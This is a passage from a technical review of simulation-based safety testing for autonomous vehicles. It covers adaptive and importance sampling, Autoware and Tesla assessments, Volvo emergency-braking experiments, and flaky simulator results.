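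A later method corrects the surrogate throughout the test. In *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (2025), Yang, Xu and colleagues use a neural network to predict failure from the starting situation, and retrain it as results come in. When there are too few tests for retraining, they adjust weights instead. The retraining version also uses defensive sampling, so that every failure still has some chance of being sampled.

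### Balancing coverage and risk

In October 2026, a group that included several researchers from the 2023 experiment described a safety assessment that outside testers could apply to any autonomous vehicle. Its two parts sample in different ways.

The Behavioral Competency Test resembles a driving exam. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, explain that it neither follows the nominal distribution nor estimates a crash rate. Instead, it spreads test cases over the whole range of a scenario and packs them more closely where the risk is higher. When the car passes a case, the test assumes that it would also pass similar cases within a radius of

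1 / risk

If one case is twice as risky as another, its radius is half as long. With two parameters, it covers a quarter of the area, so the riskier region needs about four times as many cases.

For a vehicle cutting in, the parameters are its distance from the tested car and their relative speed. The risk depends on how hard the car must brake to avoid a crash, compared with how hard human drivers braked in recorded cut-ins. The test excludes trivial cases and those in which a crash is unavoidable. This left 36 cut-in cases, and the car drove each one three times.

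Liu and colleagues describe a pass as giving 95% confidence that the car has the competency. This confidence depends heavily on their assumption that the probability of a hidden failure near a passed case is zero. Their own results give reason to doubt that assumption, because one fault in Autoware appeared only when another vehicle was in a particular position relative to the car. A fault that narrow could easily lie between two passed cases.

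The second part, the Driving Intelligence Test, puts the car in continuous traffic and estimates its crash rate with importance weights. It selects the most threatening vehicle in the same way as the 2023 method, but a fixed rule sets the altered probabilities, in place of a trained network. (The published rule multiplies a set of probabilities by 3,000, which cannot produce valid probabilities. Anyone rebuilding the test would need the code or a correction.)

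### Results for Autoware and a Tesla

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied both tests to Autoware.Universe, the latest version of Autoware, in a simulation of Mcity. Autoware.Universe passed 6 of the 14 competencies, including following another car and stopping for a pedestrian at a crosswalk.

A single collision is enough to fail a competency, so failed competencies can have very different collision rates. The vehicle collided in 2.6% of unprotected left turns (7 of 273 runs) and in 79% of runs where a pedestrian crossed away from a crosswalk. The test deliberately includes many high-risk cases, so these are not crash rates for ordinary driving.

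Autoware drove about 3,500 simulated laps in 936 hours of computing on several servers. Its estimated crash rate was 0.00301 per mile, or one crash every 330 miles, about 1,000 times the rate for human drivers in Michigan. The simulated human traffic crashed at a rate of 0.00000293 per mile, close to the real 0.000003, partly because Liu and colleagues adjusted how often simulated drivers make mistakes until the crashes matched real statistics.

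Altered traffic is much less necessary when the car crashes every 330 miles. Nominal sampling would reach the 30% precision target in about 10,000 miles, compared with about 10 million miles for a car as safe as a human driver. Liu and colleagues do not report a speed-up for this test.

The continuous traffic also exposed faults that separate scenarios might have missed. In one roundabout, Autoware planned a path around an encroaching vehicle and then got stuck. Its developers fixed the bug after Liu and colleagues reported it. The car also failed to slow for aggressive drivers when it had the right of way. In a third case, it stopped in the middle of a junction for a car facing a red light, because its predictions didn't account for traffic signals. Autoware's manual already listed that limitation.

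The tests with real vehicles were demonstrations. A Tesla Model 3 running Full Self-Driving 12.5.5 faced a dummy car turning across its path and a dummy child crossing the road, both on low robotic platforms. The Tesla passed all ten cases, five of each kind. Even if the cases had been independent random draws, ten passes would be compatible with a failure probability of up to 26%, at 95% confidence. A Lincoln MKZ running Autoware drove several laps of Mcity among virtual vehicles and had several kinds of crash, but Liu and colleagues give no crash rate for it.

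These tests are older than the October 2026 date suggests. An earlier version of the work, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (May 2025), already mentions field tests at Mcity.

Autoware's estimated crash rate was much higher in 2026 than in 2023. The 2023 estimate, for a real car at Mcity, was about 1.4 crashes per million laps, while the 2026 simulation gave about 3 crashes per thousand miles. Even if a lap were only half a mile long, the later rate would be about a thousand times higher. The software had changed, and so had the traffic, which followed simple formulas in 2023 but included inattentive drivers in 2026. Both estimates may be right for their own conditions.

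### Adoption at one carmaker

The best recent evidence on whether industry uses adaptive sampling comes from one company. In *From Research to Practice*, Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026) presented 17 studies to 21 practitioners at a leading carmaker and recorded their reactions. Two of the four researchers work at Volvo Cars. The studies all concerned end-to-end driving systems, in which a neural network turns sensor data into driving decisions. None was on dense reinforcement learning.

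Subset simulation was the clearest case of adoption, and the practitioners said it resembled techniques they already used. It estimates the probability of a rare failure in stages. A probability of 0.0001 might be split into four stages with a probability of 0.1 each, where each later stage starts from the most dangerous scenarios of the one before. The practitioners' main concern was that such methods work poorly when a scenario has many parameters.

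They called EpiTESTER highly useful for finding critical cases in their growing scenario database, but did not report using it. They were less positive about MORLOT because they found its scenarios hard to interpret and possibly unrealistic. They saw presentations of the tools but did not try them, so their approval of EpiTESTER is not evidence that its learned probabilities work better than equal ones.

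Some obstacles were unrelated to how well a sampler works. Adaptive sampling requires changing scenarios and running many simulations, but many of the company's scenarios are recordings of real drives that engineers cannot freely modify, and its systems cannot yet run large numbers of arbitrary simulations. The practitioners also found methods with many stages hard to fit into their existing tools, and they asked for a common framework for comparing methods.

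## A comparison with every scenario computed: emergency braking at Volvo Cars

The carmaker's practitioners wanted a common framework for comparing methods. A set of simulations based on crash data from Volvo Cars comes close to providing one for a single narrow problem. Researchers from Chalmers University of Technology and the University of Michigan ran all 88,440 simulations in the set, so they could check each sampler's estimate against the true answer.

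In most other comparisons, including those for SPAIS and dense reinforcement learning, the "true" value is itself an estimate. The Volvo simulator always gives the same output for the same input, so running every listed scenario gives a true value for that list with no random error. Storing the results also let Imberg, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Active Sampling*, test each sampler 500 times without repeating the simulations.

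### From 44 crashes to 88,440 simulations

The team started with 44 real rear-end crashes that happened in Sweden between 2006 and 2017, on roads with a speed limit of at least 70 kilometres per hour. They reconstructed how the two cars in each crash had moved, then replaced the following driver's braking with a simple driver model.

The model has two scenario parameters. One is how long the driver keeps looking away from the road after the car ahead has become a threat, from 0 to 6.6 seconds in steps of 0.1, which gives 67 values. The other is how hard the driver brakes after looking back, with 15 levels from 3.3 to 10.3 metres per second squared. Each crash has 67 × 15 = 1,005 variants, so the 44 crashes have 44,220 in total. The team simulated every variant twice, once with the driver alone (the baseline) and once with automatic emergency braking.

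The system under test was an emergency brake from the software company Zenseact, built for internal testing and not for sale. It prevented 84.5% of the baseline crashes and cut the average impact speed from 26.3 to 3.0 kilometres per hour, counting prevented crashes as zero. A sampler has to estimate these true values from a small share of the simulations.

Finding a crash is easy here, because 38.5% of the baseline scenarios end in one. By the formula for rare failures, seven uniform draws have a better than 95% chance of including at least one crash. Estimating precisely how much the brake helps is the difficult part.

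The 38.5% figure gives every variant equal weight, but some variants are far more likely than others. In the nominal distribution, the driver is already looking at the road in 85.4% of cases, and a driver who is watching can usually brake in time. Crashes are therefore probably much rarer among scenarios drawn from that distribution.

### How active sampling works

Active sampling, the method that Imberg and colleagues introduced, is adaptive importance sampling guided by predictions. It first simulates the worst variant of each of the 44 crashes, with the longest glance and the weakest braking, to find the highest possible impact speed. It then repeats a cycle:

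1. Fit a prediction model to all the results so far. The main experiments used a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees.
2. Predict the outcome of every scenario on the list.
3. Use the predictions to give each scenario a new sampling probability.
4. Draw a batch, usually of ten scenarios, and simulate each with and without the emergency brake.
5. Update the estimate, using importance weights to correct for the altered probabilities.

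The cycle ends when the estimated error falls below a target or the simulation budget runs out. For example, if experts agree that a difference of five percentage points in the share of crashes prevented does not matter in practice, the tester can stop once the standard error is below 2.5 points.

The version in Yang, Imberg and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of adaptive sampling methods in scenario generation*, a later study by the same team, makes a scenario's sampling probability proportional to

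nominal probability × √(chance of a baseline crash × [(predicted outcome − current average)² + σ²])

where σ is the typical error of the predictions. (This is not the Yang who led the work on AdaTE.)

Suppose the tester wants the average reduction in impact speed, the current estimate is 23 kilometres per hour, and σ is 5. Three scenarios have the same nominal probability:

| Chance of a baseline crash | Predicted reduction | Relative sampling probability |
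|---|---|---|
| 90% | 43 km/h | 19.6 |
| 90% | 23 km/h | 4.7 |
| 1% | 43 km/h | 2.1 |

The first scenario gets the most attention because it will probably end in a crash and its outcome is far from the average. The tester would learn little from the second if the prediction is right, since its outcome matches the average. The third will probably not end in a crash even without the brake, so the brake would have nothing to prevent.

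Without σ, the second scenario would get a probability of zero, so it would never be sampled and an error in its prediction would go undetected. A probability just above zero is also dangerous because it gives the scenario an enormous importance weight. When Imberg and colleagues left out the prediction error in tests on artificial data, the sampler did worse than simple random sampling. The full method never did worse than simple random sampling, even with a badly chosen prediction model.

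The model's predictions affect only which scenarios the sampler runs. The estimate uses simulated outcomes, so a poor model makes it noisier but does not bias it, as long as every scenario keeps a reasonable chance of being drawn.

Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, address the same danger in social science and survey research, where a model's uncertainty guides which data to collect. They warn that such sampling can do worse than uniform sampling when the uncertainty estimates are inaccurate. Their method mixes the two according to how reliable the estimates are, so it never does worse than uniform sampling.

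### Almost half the simulations of importance sampling

Imberg and colleagues compared active sampling with several alternatives, using up to 2,000 scenarios per trial. Simple random sampling and Latin hypercube sampling performed worst overall. Simple random sampling gives every scenario on the list the same probability. Latin hypercube sampling, like Halton sampling, spreads its draws evenly over the range of each parameter.

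Uniform sampling works badly here because the nominal probabilities are very uneven. Only one in 67 uniform draws has a glance of zero seconds, by far the most common situation, while many have glances of several seconds, which hardly ever happen. A few likely scenarios therefore have most of the weight in the estimate, and the result depends heavily on whether the sampler draws them.

The main competitors were two forms of importance sampling with probabilities that were fixed but far from uniform. Density sampling, which other studies call Monte Carlo sampling, uses the nominal probabilities. Severity sampling also favours long glances, weak braking and crashes with a high maximum impact speed.

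Active sampling consistently beat the best competitor after about 400 scenarios when estimating the share of crashes prevented, and after about 700 when estimating the reduction in impact speed. Before that, it had too few results to learn from. At 2,000 scenarios, its typical error was 20% to 39% lower than that of importance sampling, and it needed up to 46% fewer scenarios for the same precision. In *Improving pre-crash safety systems*, a doctoral thesis that includes both studies, Yang (2025) rounds this to "almost 50% fewer simulations".

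The 46% is a best case that applies when the sampler is judged on the quantity it was set to estimate. A sampler set to estimate impact speed was only about as good as traditional methods at estimating the share of crashes prevented, and vice versa.

The saving from active sampling over importance sampling is also small compared with the saving from sampling at all. Running the whole list took about 50 hours on 26 parallel threads. With 2,000 scenarios, which is 4.5% of the list or a little over two hours of computing, active sampling estimated the reduction in impact speed to within about 0.5 kilometres per hour and the share of crashes prevented to within about one percentage point. If importance sampling needed 3,700 scenarios for the same precision, which corresponds to the full 46% saving, it would take just over four hours. Importance sampling would then have saved about 46 of the 50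 hours, and active sampling would have saved another two.

Active sampling took about 60 seconds on a laptop to choose 2,000 scenarios, so its gain per hour is practically the same as its gain per simulation. Guided Bayesian Optimization spent over two minutes on each scenario and lost its advantage.

### Checking the error estimates

A sampler's estimated error can be small even when its estimate is far from the true value, as happened with the cross-entropy method on the pendulum. Imberg and colleagues could test for this directly because they had computed every scenario and so knew the true value. They calculated a 95% confidence interval in each of 500 trials and counted how many contained that value.

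In small samples, clearly fewer than 95% of the confidence intervals contained the true value. With two of the three ways of calculating the interval, the share approached 95% fairly quickly as the sample grew, while the third took longer. A tester who stops as soon as the estimated error reaches the target could therefore stop too early if that happens after only a few batches. Setting a minimum number of scenarios would reduce this risk.

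### Rules that remove scenarios with known outcomes

The later study asked how much of active sampling's advantage would remain if the tester made better use of existing knowledge. In this problem, a longer glance or weaker braking never makes the outcome milder. Yang and colleagues turned this into four rules:

- If the driver alone avoids a crash, the same driver with a shorter glance or harder braking avoids it too.
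- If there is no crash without the emergency brake, there is none with it, so the second simulation is unnecessary.
- If the emergency brake prevents a crash, it also prevents the milder versions of that crash.
- If a car hits the one ahead at the maximum possible speed, because the driver did not brake at all, then all worse versions have the same impact speed.

Suppose one of the 44 crashes does not happen when the driver glances away for 1.0 second and brakes at 6.3 metres per second squared. By the first rule, it also does not happen in any variant with a glance of at most 1.0 second (11 values) and braking of at least 6.3 (9 values). That covers 99 variants, including the one simulated. The second rule makes the emergency-brake run unnecessary for all 99, so one simulation replaces 197 others.

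Deep-PrAE makes a similar assumption about milder scenarios, but uses it to calculate an upper bound. Here the tester can use the rules to infer exact outcomes and add them to the estimate.

After 6,000 simulations, active sampling had an error 32% to 89% lower with the rules than without them, depending on the quantity estimated (the abstract rounds the top figure to 90%). Random sampling error normally shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so cutting it by 89% without the rules would take more than 80 times as many simulations, or about 500,000, which is nearly six times the number of scenarios in the entire list.

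The rules helped importance sampling even more. Once both methods used them, severity sampling matched active sampling, and Yang notes in the thesis that severity sampling did better in some cases. Yang and colleagues suggest that the rules and the learning partly serve the same purpose. Active sampling uses simulations to learn where crashes don't happen, but the rules can eliminate much of that region after a few runs.

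A tester could use these rules to calculate the share of crashes prevented without random sampling. For each of the 44 crashes, the tester starts with the longest glance and the hardest braking. If that simulation ends in a crash, all weaker braking at that glance also leads to one, so the tester moves to the next shorter glance. If it doesn't, all shorter glances at that braking level are safe too, so the tester moves to the next weaker braking level. Each simulation settles a whole row or column of the 67-by-15 grid, so each original crash needs at most 67 + 15 − 1 = 81 simulations to separate the variants that crash from those that are safe.

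Doing this with and without the emergency brake takes at most 2 × 44 × 81 = 7,128 simulations, or 8% of the list, and gives the exact share of crashes prevented, provided the rules always hold. It doesn't give the average impact speed, which depends on how severe each crash is. It also works so well partly because there are only two parameters. A third parameter with 20 values could require up to 20 such searches for each crash. The method would still have been a useful baseline, because the experiment measured the effect of the rules at 6,000 simulations, close to the number needed for an exact answer.

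### Stratification

The later study also changed the quantity being estimated. Some of the 44 crashes still happen in nearly all their variants, and others in hardly any. If every simulated crash is weighted by its nominal probability, the crashes hardest to avoid dominate the average. Yang and colleagues wanted each original crash to count equally, since each represents one real event.

Stratification does this by dividing the scenarios into groups, called strata, and sampling each separately. Here each original crash is a stratum. The tester makes one estimate per stratum and averages the 44 estimates.

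Suppose there are only two original crashes. The emergency brake prevents 90% of the first one's simulated crashes and 50% of the second one's, so the true average is 70%. An unstratified sample of ten simulated crashes might contain eight from the first and two from the second. Pooling them would give 82% on average, which is too high.

Post-stratification corrects this afterwards by giving each group half the weight. The estimate then averages 70%, but half of it depends on just two simulated crashes, and its typical error is about 18 percentage points. Stratification starts by drawing five crashes from each group, which reduces the typical error to about 13 points with the same number of simulations.

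Without the rules, stratification generally improved both active sampling and severity sampling, and again made them about equally good. Active sampling without stratification gradually caught up with the stratified version as it learned which groups needed more sampling. Severity sampling could not do the same because its probabilities are fixed. With the rules, stratification improved the estimate of the share of crashes prevented but made little difference to the estimates of the reductions in impact speed and injury risk.

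Active sampling was therefore clearly better only when the tester used neither the rules nor stratification. Yang, Imberg and colleagues (2026) report the same result in the journal version, which has the same title.

Learning can still be useful. Severity sampling was the better of the two static methods, but Yang and colleagues point out that a tester could not have known this in advance. A poor choice of fixed probabilities can do worse than simple random sampling, and running more simulations does not improve the choice. Yang recommends importance sampling when the tester understands the problem and needs only a small sample, and active sampling when the required sample is large or prior knowledge is missing.

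### Processor time and waiting time

Active sampling updates its predictions only between batches. If a tester runs 4,400 scenarios, the sampler can revise its probabilities 99 times with batches of 44, but only nine times with batches of 440. With larger batches, more simulations use outdated predictions before each revision, so the tester needs more simulations and more processor time to reach the same precision.

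Yang and colleagues tried batches of 44, 132 and 440 scenarios. Precision fell only slightly between 44 and 132, and more noticeably at 440. They reported error against the number of simulations and did not publish measured waiting times, but the earlier study allows a rough estimate. Its 88,440 simulations took 50 hours on 26 threads, or about 53 seconds per simulation on one thread.

The table assumes that each scenario needs two simulations, that these can run at the same time, and that batches of 440 need 50% more scenarios for the same precision. The 50% is an illustration, not a result from the study.

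| | 4,400 scenarios in batches of 44 | 6,600 scenarios in batches of 440 |
|---|---|---|
| Processor time | 130 hours | 194 hours |
| Waiting time, 26 threads | 5.9 hours | 7.5 hours |
| Waiting time, 1,000 threads | 88 minutes | 13 minutes |

With 1,000 threads, a batch of 44 simulations leaves more than 900 threads idle, while a batch of 440 uses ten times as many threads. The test run then finishes much sooner with the larger batches, even though it needs more simulations. With 26 threads, even the small batches keep the machine busy, so larger ones only add simulations. The best batch size therefore depends on the number of threads as well as the sampler.

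Importance sampling with fixed probabilities does not update its probabilities between batches, so a tester with enough threads can run the entire sample at once. The study did not measure this advantage. With stratification, the method was about as precise as active sampling, so it should finish first on a large computer. The rules reduce the advantage because, like active sampling, they depend on earlier results, which they use to remove later simulations.

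### Two parameters and one emergency brake

The true answer here holds only for the 44,220 listed variants. All of them start from a real crash, so the 84.5% is the share of such crashes that the brake would prevent, and it does not measure how often a car crashes per kilometre. The driver model also assumes that the length of a glance is unrelated to how hard the driver brakes afterwards. Yang and colleagues found no evidence of a connection, but if there is one, all the samplers would converge on the wrong average.

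The team could compute every scenario because it varied only two parameters and started from only 44 crashes. The 2018 pedestrian crossing, by comparison, had six disturbances per pedestrian at every time step. Rules like those for glances and braking are also harder to find for other parameters, such as a pedestrian's walking speed.

Crashes were also common. A model trained on hundreds of crashes can predict where they occur, but 2,000 nominal runs at SPAIS's crossing would most likely contain none. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their methods may be less effective for finding extreme scenarios, and suggest Bayesian optimization or anomaly detection for that.

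The glance and the braking level are both fixed before a simulation starts. Active sampling uses the results of completed runs to choose later ones, but it cannot change either value during a run in response to the gap between the cars. These comparisons therefore test adaptive sampling but not state-dependent sampling.

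## When the same scenario gives different outcomes

In CARLA, the same scenario with the same settings can end in a collision on one run and pass on the next, whereas one run per scenario was enough in the Volvo simulator. An adaptive sampler uses earlier results to choose new scenarios, so when outcomes vary like this, its choices depend partly on chance.

### Where the variation comes from

Some randomness in a test is deliberate. The sampler draws scenarios at random, and simulated drivers may change lanes at random. Both depend on random seeds, so a tester who reuses the seeds gets the same draws. Flaky scenarios come from variation that remains after the tester has fixed every seed.

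Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin (2025), in *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments*, suggest several causes inside the simulator. The simulator draws images, moves traffic and reads sensors as separate tasks, and when these run in parallel, they can finish in a different order from run to run. Synchronous mode runs the tasks in a fixed order within each time step, but a faulty implementation can still allow some variation. If the simulator schedules anything by real time instead of simulated time, the result can also depend on the computer's speed. CARLA runs on Unreal Engine, a game engine that may favour fast graphics over exact repetition.

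Order matters in the physics calculations too, because computers round decimals. Adding 0.1 and 0.2 and then 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001 on an ordinary computer, while adding 0.2 and 0.3 first and then 0.1 gives 0.6. This difference can grow during a drive. It shifts a car slightly, which changes the camera image, so the driving software brakes a moment later and other cars react.

The driving software can add variation of its own. In *DeFT*, Huai, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied Apollo and Autoware, whose modules run side by side and exchange messages. The planning module uses the latest messages it has received about the car's position and the traffic. Identical messages always produce the same plan, but if one arrives late, the planner uses an older one and may choose a different path. In one Apollo scenario, the car usually stopped behind another vehicle at a red light. In a few of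 20 runs, it pulled up beside that vehicle instead, turned left from a lane meant for going straight, and hit it.

*Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, a follow-up study by Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, compared sensor readings and driving commands step by step to find where repeated runs diverge. All 220 CARLA scenarios diverged, 217 of them within the first three sets of sensor readings, so the main source was the way the simulator sets up a scenario. Fixing that could make CARLA much more repeatable. In MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, only 71 of 1,500 scenarios diverged.

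A static sampler with the same seed produces the same scenarios whatever their outcomes, but with an adaptive sampler, one changed outcome can alter every later scenario.

Results can also vary widely between seeds. Sorokin and colleagues ran a three-hour genetic search for failures of Autoware Mini, a smaller version of Autoware, six times in CARLA with the same settings. Each run found between 32 and 150 failures. This spread reflects both the sampler's random draws and any variation in the simulator.

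### How often outcomes change

Osikowicz and colleagues (2025) cut 25 long routes from a standard CARLA benchmark into 128 scenarios of about five minutes each. They ran each scenario ten times with TransFuser++, a neural driver whose own randomness they had ruled out as a cause of differing outcomes. They counted eight kinds of infraction in each run and called a scenario potentially flaky if any count differed between runs. Of the 128 scenarios, 40 (31%) were potentially flaky.

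Under this broad definition, a scenario counts as flaky even if the car fails every time, for example by running one red light in some runs and two in others. In the most variable scenario, the car drove through a street barrier in all ten runs, and only the number of collisions the sensor recorded varied, from zero to five. In another, the car met a red car at a four-way stop and sometimes crossed safely, sometimes collided and sometimes got stuck. The 31% includes both kinds of scenario, so the share that switch between safe and unsafe may be lower.

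Ten runs can also miss flaky scenarios. If each run of a scenario has a 1% chance of a collision, ten runs have only about a 10% chance of producing one.

The follow-up used a newer version of CARLA and found that 96 of 220 short scenarios (44%) were flaky. This doesn't show that CARLA had become less repeatable, because the scenarios had changed too. Counts of driving much more slowly than the surrounding traffic varied most, followed by counts of collisions with vehicles. Most other counts hardly varied. In MetaDrive, Osikowicz and colleagues found 3 flaky scenarios in 1,000. In 2025 they had found none in 200 and described the simulator as fully deterministic. The two results are compatible, since finding none in 200 is consistent with a rate of up to 1.5%.

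Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, counted changes in the pass-or-fail result. They fixed the seeds they could control, used synchronous mode and ran each scenario ten times. The requirements were to stay in lane, keep at least half a metre from other vehicles, keep the same distance from fixed objects, and reach the destination. The last column gives the range across these requirements.

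| Driving software | Simulator | Scenarios | Share with a changed result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in driver | CARLA | 1,000 | 4–16% |
| Pylot, with separate perception and control modules | CARLA | 1,000 | 0–6% |
| TransFuser | CARLA | 100 | 0–40% |
| Built-in driver | BeamNG | 1,000 | 22–74% |
| Built-in driver, alone on a one-lane road | BeamNG | 1,000 | 1% (lane-keeping only) |

The 74% is probably too high, because the BeamNG rates seem to include scenarios that always fail. In a second experiment, Amini and colleagues counted the scenarios that failed at least once in ten runs. For BeamNG, the four counts match the counts of scenarios with a changed result, which would mean that no scenario failed all ten times. But 744 scenarios failed the vehicle-distance requirement at least once in ten runs, and 712 failed it when each scenario was run only once. If each of the 744 had passed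 at least once in ten runs, a single run should have produced about 670 failures at most.

The figures for CARLA's built-in driver are also inconsistent. For lane-keeping, 611 scenarios failed at least once but only 60 gave different results across runs, so about 550 should have failed every time. Yet only 203 failed when each scenario was run once.

Pylot failed on vehicle distance in 19 of 1,000 scenarios when each was run once. When each was run ten times, it failed at least once in 66 scenarios, and the result varied between runs in 64. Nearly every scenario in which Pylot came too close to another vehicle would therefore pass on some reruns.

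### How flakiness misleads an adaptive search

Suppose 1,000 scenarios each have a 1% chance of a collision. Running each one once would produce about ten collisions. Those ten scenarios are no more dangerous than the other 990, and running each of them another 30 times would produce about three collisions in 300 runs. A genetic search would still use them as parents, and Random Neighborhood Search would spend 60 runs on their neighbours, even though the original collisions happened by chance.

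Graded scores have the same problem. The smallest minimum distance among 1,000 runs probably comes from a scenario that is fairly dangerous and also happened to go unusually badly, so the distance will tend to be larger on a rerun. Rerunning the final scenario, as in the EpiTESTER experiment, corrects its score, but by then the search has already used some of its simulations following chance results.

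Flakiness can distort a comparison between adaptive and uniform sampling in either direction. It makes an adaptive search less efficient. But if researchers report only the best score from each search, without rerunning the scenario, they overstate how dangerous the chosen scenarios are. The share of all runs that fail is a safer measure because it doesn't depend on picking the most extreme result.

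How much this matters depends on the driving software and the simulator. Huai and colleagues took 658 scenarios in which eight test generators had made Apollo collide, and reran each one nine times. Between 86% and 91% of the collisions recurred in each round of reruns, and 471 (72%) recurred in all nine. For Apollo, a first collision was therefore usually a good guide to what would happen in reruns, whereas Pylot's first near-collisions were a poor guide.

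A collision that happens in only a few runs can still reveal a real fault. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) describes discarding flaky tests, 1% to 5% of its total. This may throw away useful failures. When two members of Amini's team watched recordings of 40 flaky scenarios, they found something physically impossible in only one, where the street vanished from under the car. The others showed an unstable driver or ordinary differences between drives.

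### Repeated runs and what they cost

Running every scenario ten times would turn a search of 1,000 simulations into one of 10,000. At five minutes per simulation, the search would take about 35 days instead of 3.5. Osikowicz and colleagues consider repeating every scenario ideal but often impractical. They recommend at least a preliminary check, in which 30 scenarios are run ten times each before the main experiment. This check takes 25 hours. If it finds no flaky scenarios, up to about 10% of all scenarios could still be flaky, at 95% confidence.

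Rerunning only the failures takes far fewer simulations. Suppose 980 scenarios have a 1% chance of a collision and 20 have a 60% chance. One run of each produces about 22 collisions, 10 from the first group and 12 from the second. The tester reruns those 22 scenarios three times each and keeps any that collide again at least once. This adds 66 simulations, about 7% of the original 1,000. It keeps about 11 of the 12 dangerous scenarios and rejects nearly all of the other 10. The tester still misses the eight dangerous scenarios that passed on their first run.

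An adaptive search has to do these reruns before the sampler uses the result to choose its next scenarios. Rerunning failures can confirm them, but it finds fewer new ones than running the same number of simulations on new scenarios. In the Pylot experiment, 10,000 simulations spread over 1,000 scenarios found 66 scenarios that failed the vehicle-distance requirement. At the single-run rate of 1.9%, 10,000 different scenarios would have produced about 190 failures.

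A classifier could reduce the number of reruns by predicting which scenarios are flaky. Amini and colleagues trained one for each of three setups, using each scenario's parameters and its scores from a single run. The classifiers had F1 scores of 0.85 for CARLA's built-in driver, 0.82 for Pylot and 0.96 for BeamNG. The F1 score combines the share of flagged scenarios that are flaky with the share of flaky scenarios that the classifier flags.

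The BeamNG score is less impressive than it looks because at least 68% of the scenarios in that setup counted as flaky, so flagging every scenario would already have scored about 0.81. Each reported score is also the best of 16 classifiers for its setup, which favours classifiers that did well by luck. The classifiers predict noticeable changes in the graded scores rather than changes between pass and fail.

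Amini and colleagues used the classifiers to decide when to stop rerunning a scenario, and compared them with a simple rule that keeps rerunning it while the scores differ noticeably. The classifiers greatly reduced the number of simulations in only one of the three setups.

| Setup | Ten runs of everything | Simple rule | Classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, built-in driver | 10,000 | 5,323 | 4,420 |
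| CARLA, Pylot | 10,000 | 7,391 | 3,631 |
| BeamNG | 10,000 | 4,153 | 4,396 |

The classifiers saved 3,760 simulations for Pylot compared with the simple rule, but their training data had taken 10,000 simulations to produce. They would have to save that many three times to make up for the training. Running every scenario ten times found slightly more extreme scores than either method did.

### Replaying or shortening a failure

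A developer who wants to fix a fault needs to reproduce it, which is a different task from measuring how often it happens. DeFT, a method from Huai and colleagues, records the messages exchanged during a drive and works out which ones the planner used for each decision. It then feeds those messages to the planner without running the rest of the system. This reproduced the faulty plan behind all 658 Apollo collisions every time, and cut the average time to reproduce a failure by 44% to 78%, depending on the test generator.

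A replay always fails until someone changes the planner, so it doesn't show whether the original scenario leads to a collision in 5% or 95% of drives. To compare samplers, researchers still need to run the full system repeatedly.

Shortening a failing test may also make it more repeatable. In *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026) removed events from failing tests and used repeated runs to check that the tests still failed. The shortened tests often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals, perhaps because fewer events were left to vary. They studied an elevator controller, a mobile robot and a robot arm, so the result may not apply to road traffic.

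### Agreement between simulators

If a simulator causes the same failure on every run, repeating the scenario in that simulator cannot show that the simulator is at fault. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, therefore run each scenario in two simulators during the search. Their method, MultiSim, favours scenarios that score badly in both simulators and have similar scores. They tested three lane-keeping systems on roads of different shapes and called a failure valid if it occurred in all three simulators in the study.

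On average, 70% of the failures MultiSim found were valid, compared with 47% for a search in one simulator. An older approach, which searches two simulators separately and then combines the results, reached 65%. Most of the improvement in validity therefore came from using a second simulator, but MultiSim, which searches in both at once, also found up to 3.4 times as many valid failures as the older approach.

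MultiSim runs each scenario in two simulators, but it was about as efficient as a single simulator at finding valid failures. Requiring the simulators to agree also rejects real faults that only one of them can represent. Chance can affect agreement too. If a flaky scenario independently fails in 30% of runs in each simulator, one run in each will show both failing only 9% of the time.

### Mixing fast and detailed simulation

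SimFusion uses a fast, crude simulator wherever it predicts that a detailed one would give the same result. It ran 31% fewer detailed simulations than a search that used only the detailed simulator. However, the two simulators gave the same result mostly in safe scenarios, and the crude one often missed failures. When Sorokin and colleagues reran a sample of scenarios that had passed in the crude simulator, 20% of the emergency braking scenarios and 16% of the highway driving scenarios failed in the detailed one.

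Training the prediction model for Autoware took 7.4 hours of simulation. Spread over six searches, this raised the average time per confirmed failure from 44 to 62 seconds. If a tester ran only one three-hour braking search, the average would rise to about 152 seconds, slightly more than the 142 seconds needed with the detailed simulator alone. The method therefore saves time only if the tester reuses the model.

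Choosing the simulator at random also worked fairly well. The trained model found 17% more failures than random choice for Autoware and 22% more for the highway planner. In the highway test, SimFusion found about 44 failures per search, so random choice would have found about 36. The detailed simulator alone found 16, so most of the gain came from mixing the simulators and a smaller part from learning when to use each.

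SimFusion does little about flakiness. Its training data contain 1,184 simulations of 592 scenarios, with each scenario run once in each simulator. If a scenario always passes in the crude simulator but fails in half of the detailed runs, the model is as likely to learn that the simulators agree as that they disagree.

### What a reproducible comparison must publish

Researchers should publish separate seeds for the sampler, the simulated traffic and the driving software. They should also give the exact versions of the simulator and the driving software, state whether the simulator ran in synchronous mode, and describe the computer, since its speed can affect timing.

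A paper should report the failure detector's settings for every method, including the baseline, because one unexplained setting was enough to create MORLOT's apparent advantage. It should also count training runs in the simulation budget and state how many searches shared them.

A stress test needs two repeat counts, one for independent searches and one for runs of each scenario. The rule for combining repeated runs matters as much as their number. A scenario that fails in 10% of runs has a 65% chance of being counted as a failure if at least one of ten runs must fail, but almost no chance if more than half must fail. Two samplers can be compared only if both use the same rule and the same number of runs per scenario.

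The code and the seed are enough to recreate a static sampler's list of scenarios, but not an adaptive sampler's if the simulator is flaky. In that case, researchers also need to publish every scenario in the order the sampler chose it, with the outcome of every run, including passes and discarded runs. Other testers can then rerun the same scenarios even if they cannot repeat the search.
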